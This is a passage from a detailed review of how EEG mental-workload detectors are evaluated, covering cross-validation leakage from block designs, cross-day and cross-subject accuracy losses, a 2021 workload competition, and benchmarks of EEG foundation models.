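Most published accuracy figures for EEG workload detectors come from recordings that researchers classified after the experiment. The figures depend heavily on how the researchers split each recording into training and test data. When other groups have re-analysed recordings with a stricter split, accuracy has usually fallen, sometimes to little better than guessing.

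### Recognising the block instead of the workload

Experimenters can't switch a person's workload on and off every second, so they hold it constant for a block of time. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, report blocks of 40 seconds to 10 minutes for the n-back task and 4 to 15 minutes for the MATB. (A pBCI, or passive brain–computer interface, estimates a user's state from brain signals without the user trying to control anything.) The analyst then cuts each block into epochs of a second or two and gives every epoch in the block the same label.

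The signals drift during a recording for reasons unrelated to the task. Electrodes shift slightly, nervous participants calm down, and others become drowsy. Someone with tired eyes may start squinting, which adds high-frequency power from the facial muscles. Two epochs from the same block therefore resemble each other partly because the workload was the same and partly because they were recorded within the same few minutes.

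Researchers usually test a classifier by k-fold cross-validation. They divide the epochs into k groups, often ten, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each group has been tested once. If they assign epochs to groups at random, nearly every test epoch has close neighbours from its own block in the training data.

Suppose a person does a two-minute easy block and then a two-minute hard one, and the software cuts each into 60 two-second epochs. Suppose also that workload has no effect on this person's theta power, but that growing sleepiness raises it from 10 to 11 units during the easy block and, after a short break, from 11.5 to 12.5 during the hard one. Random ten-fold cross-validation repeatedly trains a classifier on 108 epochs and tests it on the other 12. Each time, the classifier learns a threshold of about 11.25 and labels all 12 test epochs correctly. Its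 accuracy is 100%, although the signal contains no information about workload. If the person then does another easy block, in which theta power rises from 13 to 14, the classifier labels all 60 epochs "hard".

In a real recording, many features drift at once, some up, some down and some back and forth. Their combined values can identify a particular block even when easy and hard blocks alternate, so a flexible classifier can learn which label belongs to each part of the session.

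In some datasets, no split of a single person's recording can separate the effect of workload from the effect of time, because each condition has only one block. Hugging Face's *STEW* page describes one such public dataset, in which 48 people had their EEG recorded for 2.5 minutes at rest and then for 2.5 minutes of multitasking. Kingphai (2024), in *Deep Learning Classification Model of Mental Workload Levels using EEG Signals*, trains on earlier data and tests on later data instead of splitting at random, but when each condition has only one block, its training and test data still come from that same block.

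### Three datasets split in four ways

Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of the effect on three n-back datasets with 74 participants in total. They divided each person's data into three sets recorded at different times. In one dataset, the sets came from separate days because participants returned one and two weeks after their first session. The two-second epochs did not overlap, so no test epoch shared data with a training epoch.

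The team trained four classifiers to tell two n-back levels apart. The simplest, which has nothing to tune, compares how the electrodes' signals vary together against the average pattern for each level. The second makes the same comparison in four frequency bands, using the eight most informative electrodes for each band. The third selects 18 features from the power in each band. The fourth, filter-bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between the two levels, then selects 18 of the resulting 80 features.

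| Classifier | Train on first set, test on later two | Train on two sets, test on the third | Ten-fold, epochs in order | Ten-fold, epochs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode pattern, untuned | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Electrode pattern by band | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Band power | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| FBCSP | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

Chance is 50% throughout. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy may differ by up to 12.7 percentage points for the electrode-pattern classifiers and up to 30.4 for FBCSP. These are the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the first and last columns. The average accuracies in those columns differ by 8.9 points for the band-by-band version and 19.3 for FBCSP.

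Part of the gap could come from the amount of training data rather than from inflated accuracy, because the shuffled test trains on nine-tenths of the data and the strictest test on only a third. But doubling the training data from one set to two raised accuracy by two to four points, and none of those gains was statistically significant. Shuffling is not the main cause either. Ten-fold cross-validation with the epochs left in order gave nearly as high an accuracy, because it still put parts of the same set in both the training and test data.

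The split also changed which classifier looked best. For the two hardest levels in each dataset, the band-by-band classifier beat all three others in the strictest test, but FBCSP beat it in both ten-fold tests. A developer who relied on the ten-fold results would have picked the wrong method for a new user with one calibration session. Schroeder and colleagues expected this pattern because a method that fits its training data more closely can also exploit more of the drift. This effect alone may explain a published result in which an elaborate new model beats a simple old one.

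Keeping blocks whole when splitting the data does not prevent inflated accuracy if all the blocks of one condition are recorded in a row. On each day of the three-day dataset, participants did three consecutive runs of the same n-back level. When the team used only the first day, accuracy was on average 10.1% higher than across the three days, even with the two stricter splits.

The strict figures may be somewhat low. Schroeder and colleagues call their first test overly conservative. They removed faulty channels but not blinks or muscle activity, so better cleaning would probably have raised the figures in every column. They also used only two seconds of data per decision, while Hogervorst and colleagues used two minutes.

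### Relabelling the blocks at random

A drop in accuracy under a stricter split may mean that the first figure was inflated or that the stricter split is unfairly hard. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, tested for leakage directly. They took two public EEG datasets on emotion, in which 15 people watched film clips and 32 people watched one-minute music videos, and cut each clip into one-second epochs. They then swapped the labels of a random half of the clips in each category. This removes any real difference between the categories but leaves each clip with a single label, so the accuracy of a classifier that detects emotion should drop to 50%, while that of one that recognises clips should not.

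With ordinary k-fold cross-validation, accuracy on the swapped labels was 83% to 92% for the film clips and 62% to 65% for the music videos. Relabelling lowered accuracy by 1 to 13 points in 17 of 18 comparisons and raised it from 90.9% to 92.1% in the other, so later accounts of this experiment slightly overstate the result when they describe relabelling as making no difference. When White and Power instead swapped the labels of individual epochs, which also destroys the clip structure, accuracy dropped to 50%. In the comparison where relabelling raised accuracy, keeping each clip's epochs together in cross-validation, with their true labels, gave 51.7%, so nearly all of the original accuracy above chance came from recognising clips.

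In their second experiment, twelve people read, listened to speech, or rested in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds, and the software cut the recordings into five-second epochs. The five-second trials served as a benchmark because each yielded a single epoch and the tasks came in random order, so the classifiers had no block to recognise. The table gives one classifier's results for telling listening from rest using power in the frequency bands.

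| Trial length | Ordinary k-fold | Whole trials held out | Ordinary k-fold, labels swapped by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (benchmark) | 67.4% | same test | – |
| 15 seconds | 67.3% | 62.1% | 55.1% |
| 60 seconds | 77.4% | 56.3% | 73.3% |

With one-minute trials, ordinary cross-validation overestimated accuracy by 10 points and the block-wise test underestimated it by 11. For distinguishing reading from rest, the classifier's benchmark accuracy was 94.6%. Ordinary cross-validation with one-minute trials gave the same figure, and the block-wise test gave 91.6%. Leakage therefore matters most when the real difference between conditions is small, as it usually is between neighbouring workload levels.

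The worked example shows one way a block-wise test can underestimate accuracy. Suppose the person does four blocks in the order easy, hard, easy, hard, while theta power drifts upward from 10–11 in the first block to 11.5–12.5, 13–14 and 14.5–15.5 in the next three. A classifier trained on the first and last blocks puts its threshold at 12.75 and treats everything above it as hard. The second block is hard but lies below the threshold, and the third is easy but lies above it, so the classifier mislabels both. Over the four ways of holding out one easy and one hard block, accuracy averages 25%, although a signal with no information about workload should score 50%. White and Power saw accuracies as low as 41% when they combined swapped labels with block-wise testing.

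They still consider the block-wise test closer to live use, where a detector also has to classify periods it was not trained on. Their benchmark is also limited, because five seconds of listening may not put the brain in the same state as a minute of it. Researchers cannot build a similar benchmark for workload, because they cannot impose and remove mental overload every five seconds.

### How general is the problem?

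The effect varies widely between datasets. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared shuffled and blocked splits on 23 tasks recorded with fNIRS, the optical method that the A320 study used alongside EEG. Mean accuracy was 59.9% with shuffled splits and 58.6% with blocked splits. Four tasks accounted for most of the drop, and one of them lost 12.3 points. These splits shuffled whole trials, whereas White and Power shuffled short slices of the same trial, which probably explains much of the difference in results. A small average drop can hide a large drop on a particular dataset, and only a re-analysis shows which datasets are affected.

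Another defence, that filtering removes the drift, is not enough for workload studies. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends an experiment that classified which of 40 kinds of image a person was viewing, after critics attributed its results to the block design. It attributes the problem to unfiltered data, in which the baseline voltage wanders slowly, and puts the contribution of timing at less than 5% after proper filtering. But Schroeder and colleagues removed frequencies below 1 Hz, White and Power removed those below 0.5 Hz, and both still found large inflation. A filter removes slow changes in voltage, but if drowsiness gradually strengthens the alpha rhythm, that change remains because it occurs at frequencies the classifier uses.

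Epochs can leak a person's identity as well as the block. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows this with EEG-like data from 30 subjects. A classifier scored 97% when every subject had epochs in both the training and test data, but 26 percentage points lower on subjects who were not in the training data. According to the guide, the first test is easier because it uses new epochs from known people. That test can be appropriate for a detector that only its original users will wear, but many papers present the results as though they held for anyone. Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert Kabban (2021), in *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning*, cite a review of 108 deep-learning EEG models built on several people's data, of which only 23 had been tested on people outside the training set.

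Kamrud and colleagues also rebuilt published models, including one for driver fatigue. In the original study, twelve people drove in a simulator, and the team labelled five minutes from early in the drive "normal" and the last five minutes "fatigued", which again makes one block per state. The published accuracy was 96.8%. Kamrud and colleagues reached 83% with the design as described, and 91% after searching for better settings. The same type of model scored 54% on drivers outside the training data. These results don't show how much of the higher accuracy came from recognising blocks and how much from training on the same driver's data, and a detector calibrated to each driver might do better than 54%. Finding out would require a second normal and a second fatigued period for each driver, which the recordings lack.

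### Missing details, code and data

Papers often describe their data splits in too little detail for readers to discount inflated accuracy figures. Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer (2024), in *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG*, checked 59 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload from EEG. Of these, 93% named their method of splitting the data, but only a quarter of that group, about 14 studies, gave details such as the number of folds or whether the split followed sessions. In 17% of the 59 studies, it was unclear whether the reported score came from training, validation or test data.

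Developers try many settings and keep the one that scores best. Its score on the data used to choose it will be too high, because the best score is partly luck. An unbiased estimate requires separate test data not used in the choice. Only 34% of the studies reported results on such a test set, and only five papers stated the chance level.

Other researchers can seldom repeat the analyses. Two of the studies shared their data-processing code, three shared their model code, and none shared a trained model. Nearly three-quarters recorded their own data, but only three of these offered the raw data on request, and two offered processed data. Demirezen and colleagues did not examine whether reporting had improved over time, so the newest papers may be better than the set as a whole.

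### Small samples and many choices

Most of the 59 studies had 15 participants or fewer. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of, say, 12 percentage points, an average of 75% in a 15-person study is compatible with a true average from about 68% to 82%.

Studies with small samples can also miss real effects. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy learning theory validated 20 years later* describes the first result from EEGManyLabs, a project that repeats well-known EEG experiments in many laboratories. A 2005 study of 17 people did not find a predicted brain response to unexpected rewards and disappointments. Thirteen laboratories repeated it with 370 people and found the response. The experiment did not concern workload, but most workload studies are no larger than the 2005 study.

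Analysts also choose filters, electrodes, frequency bands and epoch length, and each extra analysis is another chance of a false positive. They can choose between workload indices too. Two common EEG ones are frontal theta power divided by parietal alpha power, and the "engagement index", which is beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta. Idesis and colleagues consider it unclear how the two compare, and the data they cite come from four people. They also describe a study in which a heavier load lowered alpha but did not change theta while people memorised material, and raised theta but did not change alpha while they recognised it. A researcher who chose the band after seeing the results could have reported a successful marker in both cases.

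The EEGManyPipelines project aims to measure how much such freedom affects results. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines* report, 168 teams from 37 countries each analysed the same EEG dataset in their own way. The data, described in *The EEGManyPipelines Dataset*, are recordings of 33 people doing a long-term memory task, with eight hypotheses to test. For workload classifiers, the reversal that Schroeder and colleagues found already shows that a single choice can change a paper's conclusion.

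### Eye and muscle activity in the EEG

A model can perform well under a strict split between training and test data and still rely little on brain activity. Kingphai compared several ways of cleaning the STEW recordings before training neural networks on them. One automatic method of removing artefacts significantly improved the results, but the more sophisticated networks also did well on raw data. Kingphai takes this as a sign that they need less cleaning.

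Eye movements alone might explain how classifiers distinguish work from rest in STEW. In the working condition, people compare numbers in two panes of a screen and search a simulated telephone directory, and raw EEG picks up many of their eye movements. Researchers can check this explanation by training a classifier only on the eye signals. If it does as well as one trained on EEG, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the result to brain activity. A detector based on eye movements might still be useful, but it would probably fail in a job where people look around just as much when they have little to do.

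### Replications of workload markers and commercial indices

At least one deliberate replication has reproduced the basic laboratory effects. In *Pre-stimulus BOLD-network activation modulates EEG spectral activity during working memory retention*, 22 people held more or less material in memory. As in an earlier study, the larger load raised theta power, most strongly at the front midline electrode Fz, and lowered alpha power at the parietal electrode Pz. These are again group averages. By the same calculation as for the A320 pilots' heart rates, theta would have failed to rise in about five of the 22 people.

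Evidence on commercial headsets is less encouraging. *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG* (So, Wong and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from 20 people wearing a wireless device with a single EEG channel. Theta power rose with difficulty in all four tasks, which included arithmetic and finger tapping, and a classifier reached 65% to 75% accuracy. The single frontal electrode sits close to the eyes, so it can pick up eye movements. One author worked for NeuroSky, which makes such headsets.

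Kamrud and colleagues re-analyzed recordings from students who watched easy and confusing lecture videos while wearing a single-channel NeuroSky headset, whose software outputs proprietary "attention" and "meditation" scores. An earlier team had combined these scores with ordinary EEG features and reported 73% accuracy in detecting confusion, but it had also given its classifier each video's predefined label, confusing or not. Without that label, Kamrud and colleagues obtained 69% accuracy with all the students mixed together and 58% on students outside the training data. Confusion is not the same as workload, and the test did not isolate the two proprietary scores, but the results offer little support for using those scores to judge the mental state of people the classifier was not trained on.

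### What a sound study reports

The order of the conditions must be settled first, because no later analysis can correct a bad one. Schroeder and colleagues recommend changing the condition from trial to trial where the task allows it, and otherwise using many short blocks rather than a few long ones. A paper should report the length and order of the blocks, the breaks between them, and the exact rule for dividing epochs into training and test data. The term "ten-fold cross-validation" is not enough, because it can describe either a split that keeps each block whole or one that puts epochs from the same block in both training and test data.

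*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends separating training and test data at block or session boundaries for a detector fitted to one person, and holding out whole people for a detector meant to work on new people. It also warns against selecting electrodes or features before the split. If an analyst picks the 18 features out of 300 that best separate easy from hard epochs across the entire recording, the choice depends partly on the test data, and even random numbers will seem to predict workload. Selection, scaling and tuning must use only the training data.

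Studies should report accuracy alongside the chance level and, where one state is more common than the other, include balanced accuracy or the AUC as well. Demirezen and colleagues also ask for a table of correct and incorrect classifications for each state, the source of the workload labels, and enough code, settings and data for someone else to reproduce the result. For a safety application, each participant's accuracy matters as much as the average, because a detector that works for twelve people and fails for three can still have a good average.

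White and Power recommend reporting the ordinary accuracy, the block-wise accuracy, and the ordinary accuracy after swapping the labels of whole trials. If the swapped labels score almost as well as the true ones, the classifier has mostly recognised blocks. The check requires no new recordings, so other researchers can run it on any public dataset with several blocks per condition.

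## Tests on later days: does a trained detector keep working?

Holding out whole blocks stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising the block, but the held-out blocks usually come from the same laboratory visit as the training data. A pilot or controller would have to put the sensors on again every working day, and a detector that needed complete retraining each time would hardly be practical. Some researchers have therefore trained classifiers on one day and tested them on another.

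### Why the signals change

Sleep, coffee, practice and re-attached electrodes can all change the recordings from one day to the next, as can sweat and drying gel, which alter the contact between electrode and skin. Practice also lowers the workload itself. If a task that was hard in the first week has become routine by the third, a low reading is correct, but the test counts it as an error because the task is still labelled "hard".

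Some changes in a signal from day to day are much easier to correct than others. Suppose a person's theta power averages 10 units in easy work and 12 in hard work on the day of calibration, so the detector's threshold is 11. If the averages are 13 and 15 the next day, the detector labels nearly everything "hard", but software can correct this by subtracting the difference between the two days' overall averages. If the averages are instead 12 in easy work and 10 in hard work, the detector is wrong most of the time, and subtraction does not help because the overall average is still 11. Only labelled data from the new day would reveal the reversal.

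### Five days in one month

*The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data on Operator Functional State* (Christensen, Estepp and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of these changes at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Eight young adults practised the MATB for about three hours, until their scores stopped improving. They were then tested on five days within a month, separated by one gap of a day, two of a week and one of two weeks, in random order. Each day they did three rounds of the task, and each round included five minutes at each of three difficulty levels. Their task scores did not change significantly from day to day, so practice probably explains little of the results.

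The team recorded EEG from 19 electrodes, along with eye and heart signals, and computed 193 features over 40-second windows that advanced five seconds at a time. They left out the medium difficulty level and trained three kinds of classifier on each person's data to tell low difficulty from high, so chance was 50%. When they drew the training and test windows at random from the same days, accuracy was about 99%. On days left out of training, the best accuracy was 83%, from a neural network trained on the other four days.

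The 16-point drop overstates the effect of a new day. Successive windows share 35 of their 40 seconds, so almost every test window in the same-day test had a near-copy in the training data. Christensen and colleagues also varied the time between training and test data. They trained the network on the first half of a five-minute block and tested it on the second half, then on a later round the same day, then on another day. Accuracy fell significantly as the gap grew from seconds to hours. It was only slightly lower between days than between rounds on the same day, and did not differ significantly between gaps of one day, one week and two weeks. Only the tests on later rounds and later days used new blocks. Much of the apparent day-to-day drift therefore already occurs within an hour or so, when the classifier has to label a new block.

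A live detector might not reach 83%, because the team scaled each test set by its own average and spread before testing. A live system would not know these values until the day was over and, as the team notes, would have to take them from the training data instead.

Some of the features that the team plotted also reversed, as in the theta example. They were higher during hard work on the first day and lower during hard work on the second, while other features kept the same direction. When the team scaled each day's data separately, which should remove shifts in overall level, accuracy was generally lower and extra training days no longer helped. Leaving out the heart and eye features lowered accuracy by about two points but did not change how stable the classifiers were across days.

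### Replacing the electrodes

Two members of the same team then tested whether re-attaching the sensors causes the loss. Estepp and Christensen (2015), in *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, trained 20 people on the MATB for at least two hours a day over five days and set a "high" difficulty for each person. On the test day, they all did two sessions 45 minutes apart, each with 15 minutes of easy work and 15 of hard. During the break, ten people kept their electrodes on, while the other ten had them removed, washed their hair, and got a new set.

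Classifiers trained on the first session averaged 85% to 90% in the second, and replacing the electrodes made no significant difference. But scores varied so much from person to person that, by a rough calculation, a comparison of groups of ten would miss a loss of ten percentage points more than half the time. Experienced researchers also attached the electrodes and checked the contact before each session. Two participants needed more gel at the start of the second session, and a pilot putting on a headset alone would have nobody to notice this.

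If the electrodes did not cause the loss of accuracy, changes in the person's physiology are the most likely cause. Estepp and Christensen doubt that sleep quality contributes much, because the earlier study found almost as large a loss within a day as between days. They concede that accuracy may have fallen as low as it could. Their argument is also weaker for night workers, whose sleep varies far more than that of volunteers who visit a laboratory on ordinary days.

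### The 2021 competition

In both Air Force studies, the researchers had all the labels while they developed their classifiers, but entrants in a 2021 competition did not. For the competition, Roy, Hinss and colleagues recorded EEG from 15 people as they did the MATB three times, exactly a week apart (*Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*, 2022). Each session had one five-minute block at each of three difficulty levels. At the easy level, participants tracked a moving target and watched gauges and warning lights. The medium level added fuel management, and the difficult level added radio messages and a faster target.

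The organisers cut the recordings into two-second epochs and removed components that came from the eyes, muscles or heart, so entrants had to rely on brain activity. They published the first two sessions with labels and the third without. Eleven teams submitted predictions for the third session, and the organisers disqualified one for an incomplete file.

| Rank | Method | Accuracy in week three |
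|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riemannian geometry, electrodes chosen for each person | 54.26% |
| 2 | Small neural network built around the electrode layout | 48.20% |
| 3 | Riemannian geometry with measures of connectivity | 48.13% |
| 4 | Riemannian geometry | 46.30% |
| 5 | Random forest on 300 standard features | 44.67% |
| 6 | Recurrent neural network on band power and entropy | 43.79% |
| 7 | Random forest on spatial patterns | 38.49% |
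| 8 | Convolutional neural network | 33.18% |
| 9 | Recurrent neural network on many kinds of feature | 31.89% |
| 10 | Recurrent and convolutional neural network | 31.32% |

Even the winner mislabelled almost half of the epochs, and the last three entries were at the chance level of 33%. Riemannian methods took three of the first four places. Like the electrode-pattern classifiers in the previous section, they compare how the electrodes' signals vary together, using a measure of distance suited to such data. The winning team also reduced the 61 electrodes to between 18 and 32, choosing a different set for each person.

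The three networks at the bottom of the table had done very well when their developers tested them across the first two sessions. Roy and colleagues suspect that these networks had too many adjustable parameters for so little data. One of the networks came from Kingphai and Moshfeghi, whose classification of EEG tests appears earlier. Without the hidden third session, these teams could have published their first results as evidence that their detectors work across days.

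The organisers calculated that guessing could plausibly reach about 38%, but their calculation assumes that the epochs are independent. Each level had only one block per session, and epochs from the same block tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. At the extreme, if every block were entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would contain only 45 independent decisions (three blocks from each of 15 people), and guessing would score above about 45% one time in twenty. Only four entries scored higher than that.

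Using single blocks also made training harder, because a classifier fitted to one person had only two examples of each level, one from each week. If that person did the difficult block last both times, the classifier could not separate difficulty from tiredness. This would tend to lower the scores, because the test blocks were new. More blocks per session might have produced better detectors.

The competition results are much lower than the 83% in the Air Force study, but the entrants had to separate three levels instead of two, from two seconds of data instead of 40, and without heart or eye signals. The participants also had only a short warm-up before each session, so they may still have been learning the task. These differences could account for most of the gap.

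### Later scores on the same recordings

Other groups have since used the competition recordings, though not always for the same test. *SPD domain-specific batch normalization to crack interpretable unsupervised domain adaptation in EEG* (2022) presents TSMNet, a neural network that uses Riemannian geometry and adjusts to each new recording without labels. It reached 54.7% across sessions, about the same as the competition's winner.

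In *Using i-vectors for subject-independent cross-session EEG transfer learning*, Lasko, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed the competition's split, training on the first two weeks and testing on the third. They borrowed a technique from speech recognition that compresses a recording of any length into a short list of numbers. Classifiers trained separately for each person averaged 44% accuracy. A single classifier trained on all 15 people's first two sessions reached 48%, and a vote among seven such systems reached 52%. The vote's accuracy for individual participants ranged from 44% to 68%.

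Results from 2026 cannot be compared directly with the competition's. *DARE-EEG* (Shao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included the competition data among the recordings used to pretrain an EEG foundation model, but evaluated the model on other datasets. *SPDAlign* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reported scores on the competition data, but trained on some participants and tested on others. Its method reached 57.6%, and four EEG foundation models scored between 47% and 50%. Because the competition used a different test, the 57.6% does not show a three-point improvement on the winner. The scores do suggest that the three workload levels remain hard to separate in these recordings, even with much newer methods.

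Li and colleagues also report 88.3% accuracy for an "oracle" version, which used the test labels to find the best rotation of each new recording's data. They conclude that differences in how brain signals reach the electrodes explain most of the loss between people, which would mean that a better correction for those differences could recover most of the lost accuracy. But the rotation has 190 adjustable numbers and each session has fewer than 450 epochs to fit them to, so some of the 88.3% probably comes from overfitting to the test labels.

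### Classifiers that stayed stable for weeks

Evidence from air traffic controllers is more favourable. Pietro Aricò and colleagues report classifiers that stayed stable for weeks. Controllers are much closer to the intended users than students who play a computer task. They also have less left to learn, so the same traffic should impose about the same workload from week to week.

The result need not conflict with the Air Force findings. A classifier can lose accuracy within the first hours and then remain stable for weeks, and Christensen and colleagues found no further significant decline between one day and two weeks. Stability does not show how accurate a classifier is, but a detector that is good enough on the second day may not need frequent retraining, which would remove one of the main practical objections to using it at work.

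### What the remedies gain and cost

Developers can try to prevent the loss by collecting more varied training data, or correct for it on the day of use. The table lists four ways to do this. Their gains were measured on different tasks and with different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Gain | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Train on several days (Christensen and colleagues) | Neural network reached 83% on a new day after four days of training; the other two classifiers did not improve consistently | Four visits with 45 minutes of task each, plus fitting the electrodes |
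| Recalibrate each day (Christensen and colleagues) | Significant minutes later, marginal in the next round, not significant the next day | Five minutes of task a day, half easy and half hard |
| Add other people's data (Lasko and colleagues) | From 44% to 48% for three levels, or 52% with seven systems combined | None beyond the user's own calibration |
| Align new data without labels (Li and colleagues) | From 49% to 55–56% for three levels, tested on new people | No extra task, but the system needs some data before it can adjust |

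Training on data from several days lets the classifier learn which features change consistently with workload. If theta rises with workload on all four days and another feature rises on two and falls on two, the classifier can learn to give theta more weight. Each user has to provide this multi-day data only once, so an employer could collect it during simulator training.

The evidence for daily recalibration is weak, although it looks like less work and the Air Force report recommends it. The team trained a classifier on the whole first day, then added 2.5 minutes of data per workload level from the second day. The gain was clearest on the data recorded immediately afterwards, but these came from the second half of the same blocks, so the classifier may have partly relied on features of those blocks rather than workload. In the next round, where this was impossible, the gain fell just short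 of significance (p = 0.08), although with eight participants the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

Recalibration may also be needed more than once a day. If most of the loss occurs within hours, a calibration at the start of an eight-hour shift could be out of date well before the end. During recalibration, the user also has to do a task that is hard enough to count as high workload and that resembles the job. Otherwise the classifier has to transfer between tasks as well as between days.

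Methods that adapt without labels avoid this burden. No team in the competition used the unlabelled third session to adjust its classifier. Li and colleagues tested two such adjustments with a standard neural network. Euclidean alignment transforms each recording so that its electrodes vary together, on average, in the same way as in every other recording. It raised accuracy from 48.8% to 55.2%, and a more elaborate method raised it to 56.1%.

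These methods have an advantage in the laboratory because every session contains the same mix of easy and hard work, whereas a controller may have a busy afternoon on Monday and a quiet night on Tuesday. Suppose again that theta averages 10 in easy work and 12 in hard work, and that the calibration day had equal amounts of both. If the quiet night contains only easy work, its average is 10. Software designed for a constant mix treats the lower average as drift and moves the threshold from 11 to 10, so it classifies about half of the easy epochs as hard.

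Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) show in *SPDIM* that earlier alignment methods can make a classifier worse when the mix of states changes between recordings. Their method adjusts a single parameter for each new recording to make the classifier's outputs more informative. It outperformed earlier methods on sleep recordings, where the proportions of the sleep stages differ from night to night. It is uncertain whether it would also do so for workload, because sleep stages are much easier to tell apart in the EEG than neighbouring levels of workload.

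## Tests on new people and new tasks

An airline could calibrate a detector for each of its pilots, but a car maker cannot do this for everyone who might drive the car. Many developers therefore want a detector that works on people who were not in its training data. It may also have to work on a task that was not in that data.

### Why people differ

Skull thickness and the folds of the cortex affect how strongly each electrode picks up brain activity, so the same activity can be strongest at different electrodes in two people. Resting alpha waves are strong in some people and almost absent in others. Their peak frequency also varies, so a fixed band of 8 to 12 cycles per second captures more alpha activity in some people than in others. People also use different strategies. In an n-back task, one person may silently repeat the letters while another pictures them. Skill also affects how well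 the difficulty labels fit, since an expert may find the "hard" version of a task easy.

In the heart-rate example from the section on controlled experiments, the average was 8 beats per minute higher under high workload, single readings had a standard deviation of 10, and a detector calibrated to the user's averages was right 66% of the time. Suppose that resting heart rates also differ between people with a standard deviation of 10. For a new user, whose averages are unknown, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and accuracy falls to 61%. If better sensors and longer averaging then reduce the standard deviation of single readings from 10 to 4, accuracy rises to 84% for a known user but only to 64% for a new one, because the differences between people remain. Tests on known users may therefore overstate how much an improvement would help new users.

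Recording a new user at rest for a few minutes and subtracting those values would remove baseline differences. It would not help with a person whose heart rate rises by 2 beats per minute instead of 8, or whose theta power falls under load.

### How leave-one-subject-out testing works

In a leave-one-subject-out test, the usual form of the cross-subject test described earlier, researchers train the classifier on all participants but one and test it on the person left out. They repeat this for each participant and average the scores. The training data contain no epochs from the same block as a test epoch, so the classifier cannot score well by recognising the block.

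*FOCUS* (2026), which presents a compact neural network for EEG, uses this test on eleven people aged 20 to 40. They solved reasoning puzzles, did arithmetic and played the video game Flappy Bird, each in an easy and a hard version lasting two minutes. The software divides each recording into twelve 10-second samples, so every test person contributes 12 easy and 12 hard samples per task, and chance accuracy is 50%.

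This gives 264 samples per task, but they come from only 22 blocks, one easy and one hard for each person. In the extreme case where a classifier gets all the samples in a block right or all of them wrong, guessing would score 68% or more about one time in fifteen. A score of 65% or 70% on one of these tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier works on new people.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG-FM-Compass* that the test also relies on developers already having labelled data from many people who used the same headset for the same task. The "new" person is usually just a different individual with the same headset and task. A 55-year-old air traffic controller with a different headset would differ from the training group in several ways.

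### The accuracy lost with a new user

A 2025 review of adaptive systems reports an average accuracy of 85.6% for known users and 80.3% for new ones. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap of about five points may understate how much accuracy drops for new users. Suppose one team reaches 75% for known users on a difficult classification problem and doesn't test new users, for whom accuracy would have been 55%. A second team, working on an easier problem, reports 96% for known users and 80% for new ones. The published averages would be 85.5% and 80%, a gap of 5.5 points, although the true losses are 20 and 16 points. Teams may also be less likely to publish near-chance results for new users. In addition, averages that mix two-class and three-class problems have no common chance level.

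Testing one method both ways on the same recordings is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this with EEGMat, a public dataset of 36 people who rested and then did mental arithmetic. They report balanced accuracy, so chance is 50%. A conventional method, which finds the combinations of electrodes that best separate the two states, scored 95.6% when trained on 60% of a person's own data and 67.4% when tested on new people.

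That 28-point drop probably overstates the loss. EEGMat has one resting recording and one arithmetic recording per person, so a classifier trained on part of each can recognise the recording instead of the mental state, which raises only the first score.

Some neural networks did better on new people than on known ones. Deformer scored 71.7% on new people when it was trained on 35 others, and 52.0% on known people when it was trained on a few minutes of each person's own EEG, which is very little data for a neural network. Whether calibration data from the user are more useful than a large amount of data from others therefore depends on the method. It is also possible to train on both, as Lasko and colleagues did with the competition recordings.

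### What EEG foundation models have improved

An EEG foundation model is a large network that developers first train on many unlabelled recordings and then adapt to a particular task. In the most common kind of pretraining, software cuts the EEG into short patches and hides some of them, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the rest. Developers then add an output layer for the new task and train either that layer alone (linear probing) or the whole network (full fine-tuning).

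Developers hope that a network pretrained on EEG from thousands of people will work better on a new person. Pretraining needs no workload labels, so they can use hospital and sleep recordings as well as data from laboratory experiments. One model, REVE, was pretrained on more than 61,000 hours of EEG.

The largest comparison so far supports part of this hope. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, tested 30 foundation models and 25 models without such pretraining on 57 tasks, including sleep staging, imagined movement and emotion detection. The foundation models did better on most tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team also trained ten of the architectures from random starting values. The pretrained versions scored 8.2 percentage points higher on average with all the labelled data, but only 0.4 points higher with 2% of it. This is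 discouraging for workload detection, where labelled data are scarce.

More pretraining data also helped. When Chen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on 30,000 hours of EEG instead of 600, its average accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points on known people and 4.2 points on new ones.

Benchmark results conflict on whether larger networks are better. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on 58 tasks and found that larger models and those pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size, and the smaller version of REVE often beat the larger one. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit either. With only ten models, Lu, Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from that of other differences, such as newer designs and more varied training data. Chen and colleagues' experiment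 gives stronger evidence about the effect of pretraining data because they kept the architecture fixed.

### Scores on workload and vigilance

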